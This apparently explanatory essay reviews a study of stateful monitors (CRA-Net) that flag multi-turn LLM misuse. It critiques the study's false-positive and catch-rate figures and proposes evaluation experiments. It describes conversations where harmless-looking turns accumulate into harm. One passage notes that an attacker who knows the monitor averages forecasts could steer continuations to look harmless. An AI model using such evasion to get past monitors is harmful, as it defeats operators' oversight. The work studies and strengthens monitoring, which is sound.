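A monitor's measured false positive rate can depend heavily on which benign conversations are used to test it. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) study what they call conversational risk accumulation, where individually acceptable turns add up to harm. Their monitor, CRA-Net, tracks how far a conversation drifts from its starting point, how much sensitive information it has revealed, and whether the model is refusing less often. A variant, CRA-Net DA, is also trained to rely less on features of one type of attack.

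They generated 600 harmful conversations and 600 benign ones of the same length and on similar topics, and tested the monitors on 240 of these that they had not used to train the monitors or set thresholds. They then had a language model paraphrase the templates behind the conversations and repeated the whole procedure. The table shows the share of benign test conversations that each monitor flagged at a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

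| Monitor | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Highest drift at any turn | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Highest smoothed drift | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| CRA-Net | 0.8% | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 29.2% | 17.5% |

CRA-Net's excellent first result depended largely on the original wording. The first two rows compare aggregation rules fairly because both use the same drift signal and the same target catch rate. Smoothing didn't help, but drift is such a weak signal here that neither version would be usable.

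Mishra and colleagues also ran the monitors on 1,000 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats. For this test, they trained the monitors on a larger set with five types of attack. At the thresholds meant to catch 90% of attacks, CRA-Net flagged 80% of the ordinary conversations and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. When they set the thresholds to flag at most 1% of ordinary conversations, CRA-Net caught 64% of attacks and CRA-Net DA caught 100%.

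The 100% catch rate is probably overstated. Raising CRA-Net DA's threshold by just 0.016, from 0.476 to 0.492, took it from flagging every ordinary conversation to flagging none, so a small change in traffic could undo the result. Raising a threshold also can't increase the catch rate on the same conversations, so the 90% reported at the lower threshold may be the target rather than a measured result. The researchers used the same 1,000 chats to set the threshold and to measure false alarms. They had first removed chats with unsafe keywords, which probably excluded many of the legitimate conversations most likely to trigger the monitor.

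A threshold set on one kind of conversation can work badly on another. With the threshold from the artificial conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of 750 attacks written by people and flagged 1.8% of benign chats. Mishra and colleagues sensibly recommend setting thresholds on benign traffic, which shows how many people the monitor will stop. An operator also needs paired conversations to test whether the monitor can distinguish harmful requests from similar benign ones, such as a burglar's questions about locks from a locksmith's.

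### The experiment that would settle the choice

To compare aggregation rules, researchers should record the branches and harm scores for each conversation once, then apply every rule to the same records. The rules should include at least the mean, the maximum, a tail average and the highest average among groups of similar branches. Each rule needs a separate threshold for each number of branches, because the maximum produces more false alarms as that number grows. Researchers would set the thresholds on one set of legitimate conversations and check the false positive rates on another.

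Testing the rules on the same records also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that among 1,000 misuse conversations, the mean catches 60 that the maximum misses and misses 30 that the maximum catches. The mean's catch rate is then three percentage points higher, with a standard error of about one point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The second part of the experiment should use live attackers, because recorded attacks don't show how a real attacker reacts to being blocked. The attackers should get the same number of attempts against each rule and be able to learn from every refusal. An attacker who knows that the monitor averages its forecasts might steer the conversation so that most of its likely continuations look harmless. A catch should count only if it comes within the harm window, before the damage is done.

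The base rate determines which false positive limits are worth testing. At the same false positive rate, a rule that catches more misuse of every severity is better whatever the base rate. But one rule may do better at a 5% limit and another at 0.1%. A service with 100 misusers per million conversations can't use results at the 5% limit, because false alarms would outnumber misusers by 500 to one. Researchers can test on a dataset with plenty of misuse and then reweight the results to realistic base rates.

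Breaking down results by user group would show which groups get the most false alarms. Suppose a rule stops 1% of legitimate users, and security staff make up 2% of those users. If it stops 30% of the security staff, it stops only about 0.4% of everyone else. Another rule with the same overall rate might affect all groups about equally. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.1% separately for each of ten groups would take about 30,000 benign conversations in total, so researchers may have to accept a looser limit for small groups.

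The operator also needs to break down the catch rate by severity. In the earlier example, 90 of every 100 misusers open a roommate's file (a loss of 10 each) and ten open a company's payroll (a loss of 910 each). A rule that stops 85 of the first group and none of the second has a catch rate of 85% and prevents a loss of 850. A rule that stops only the ten who open the payroll has a catch rate of 10% but prevents a loss of 9,100.
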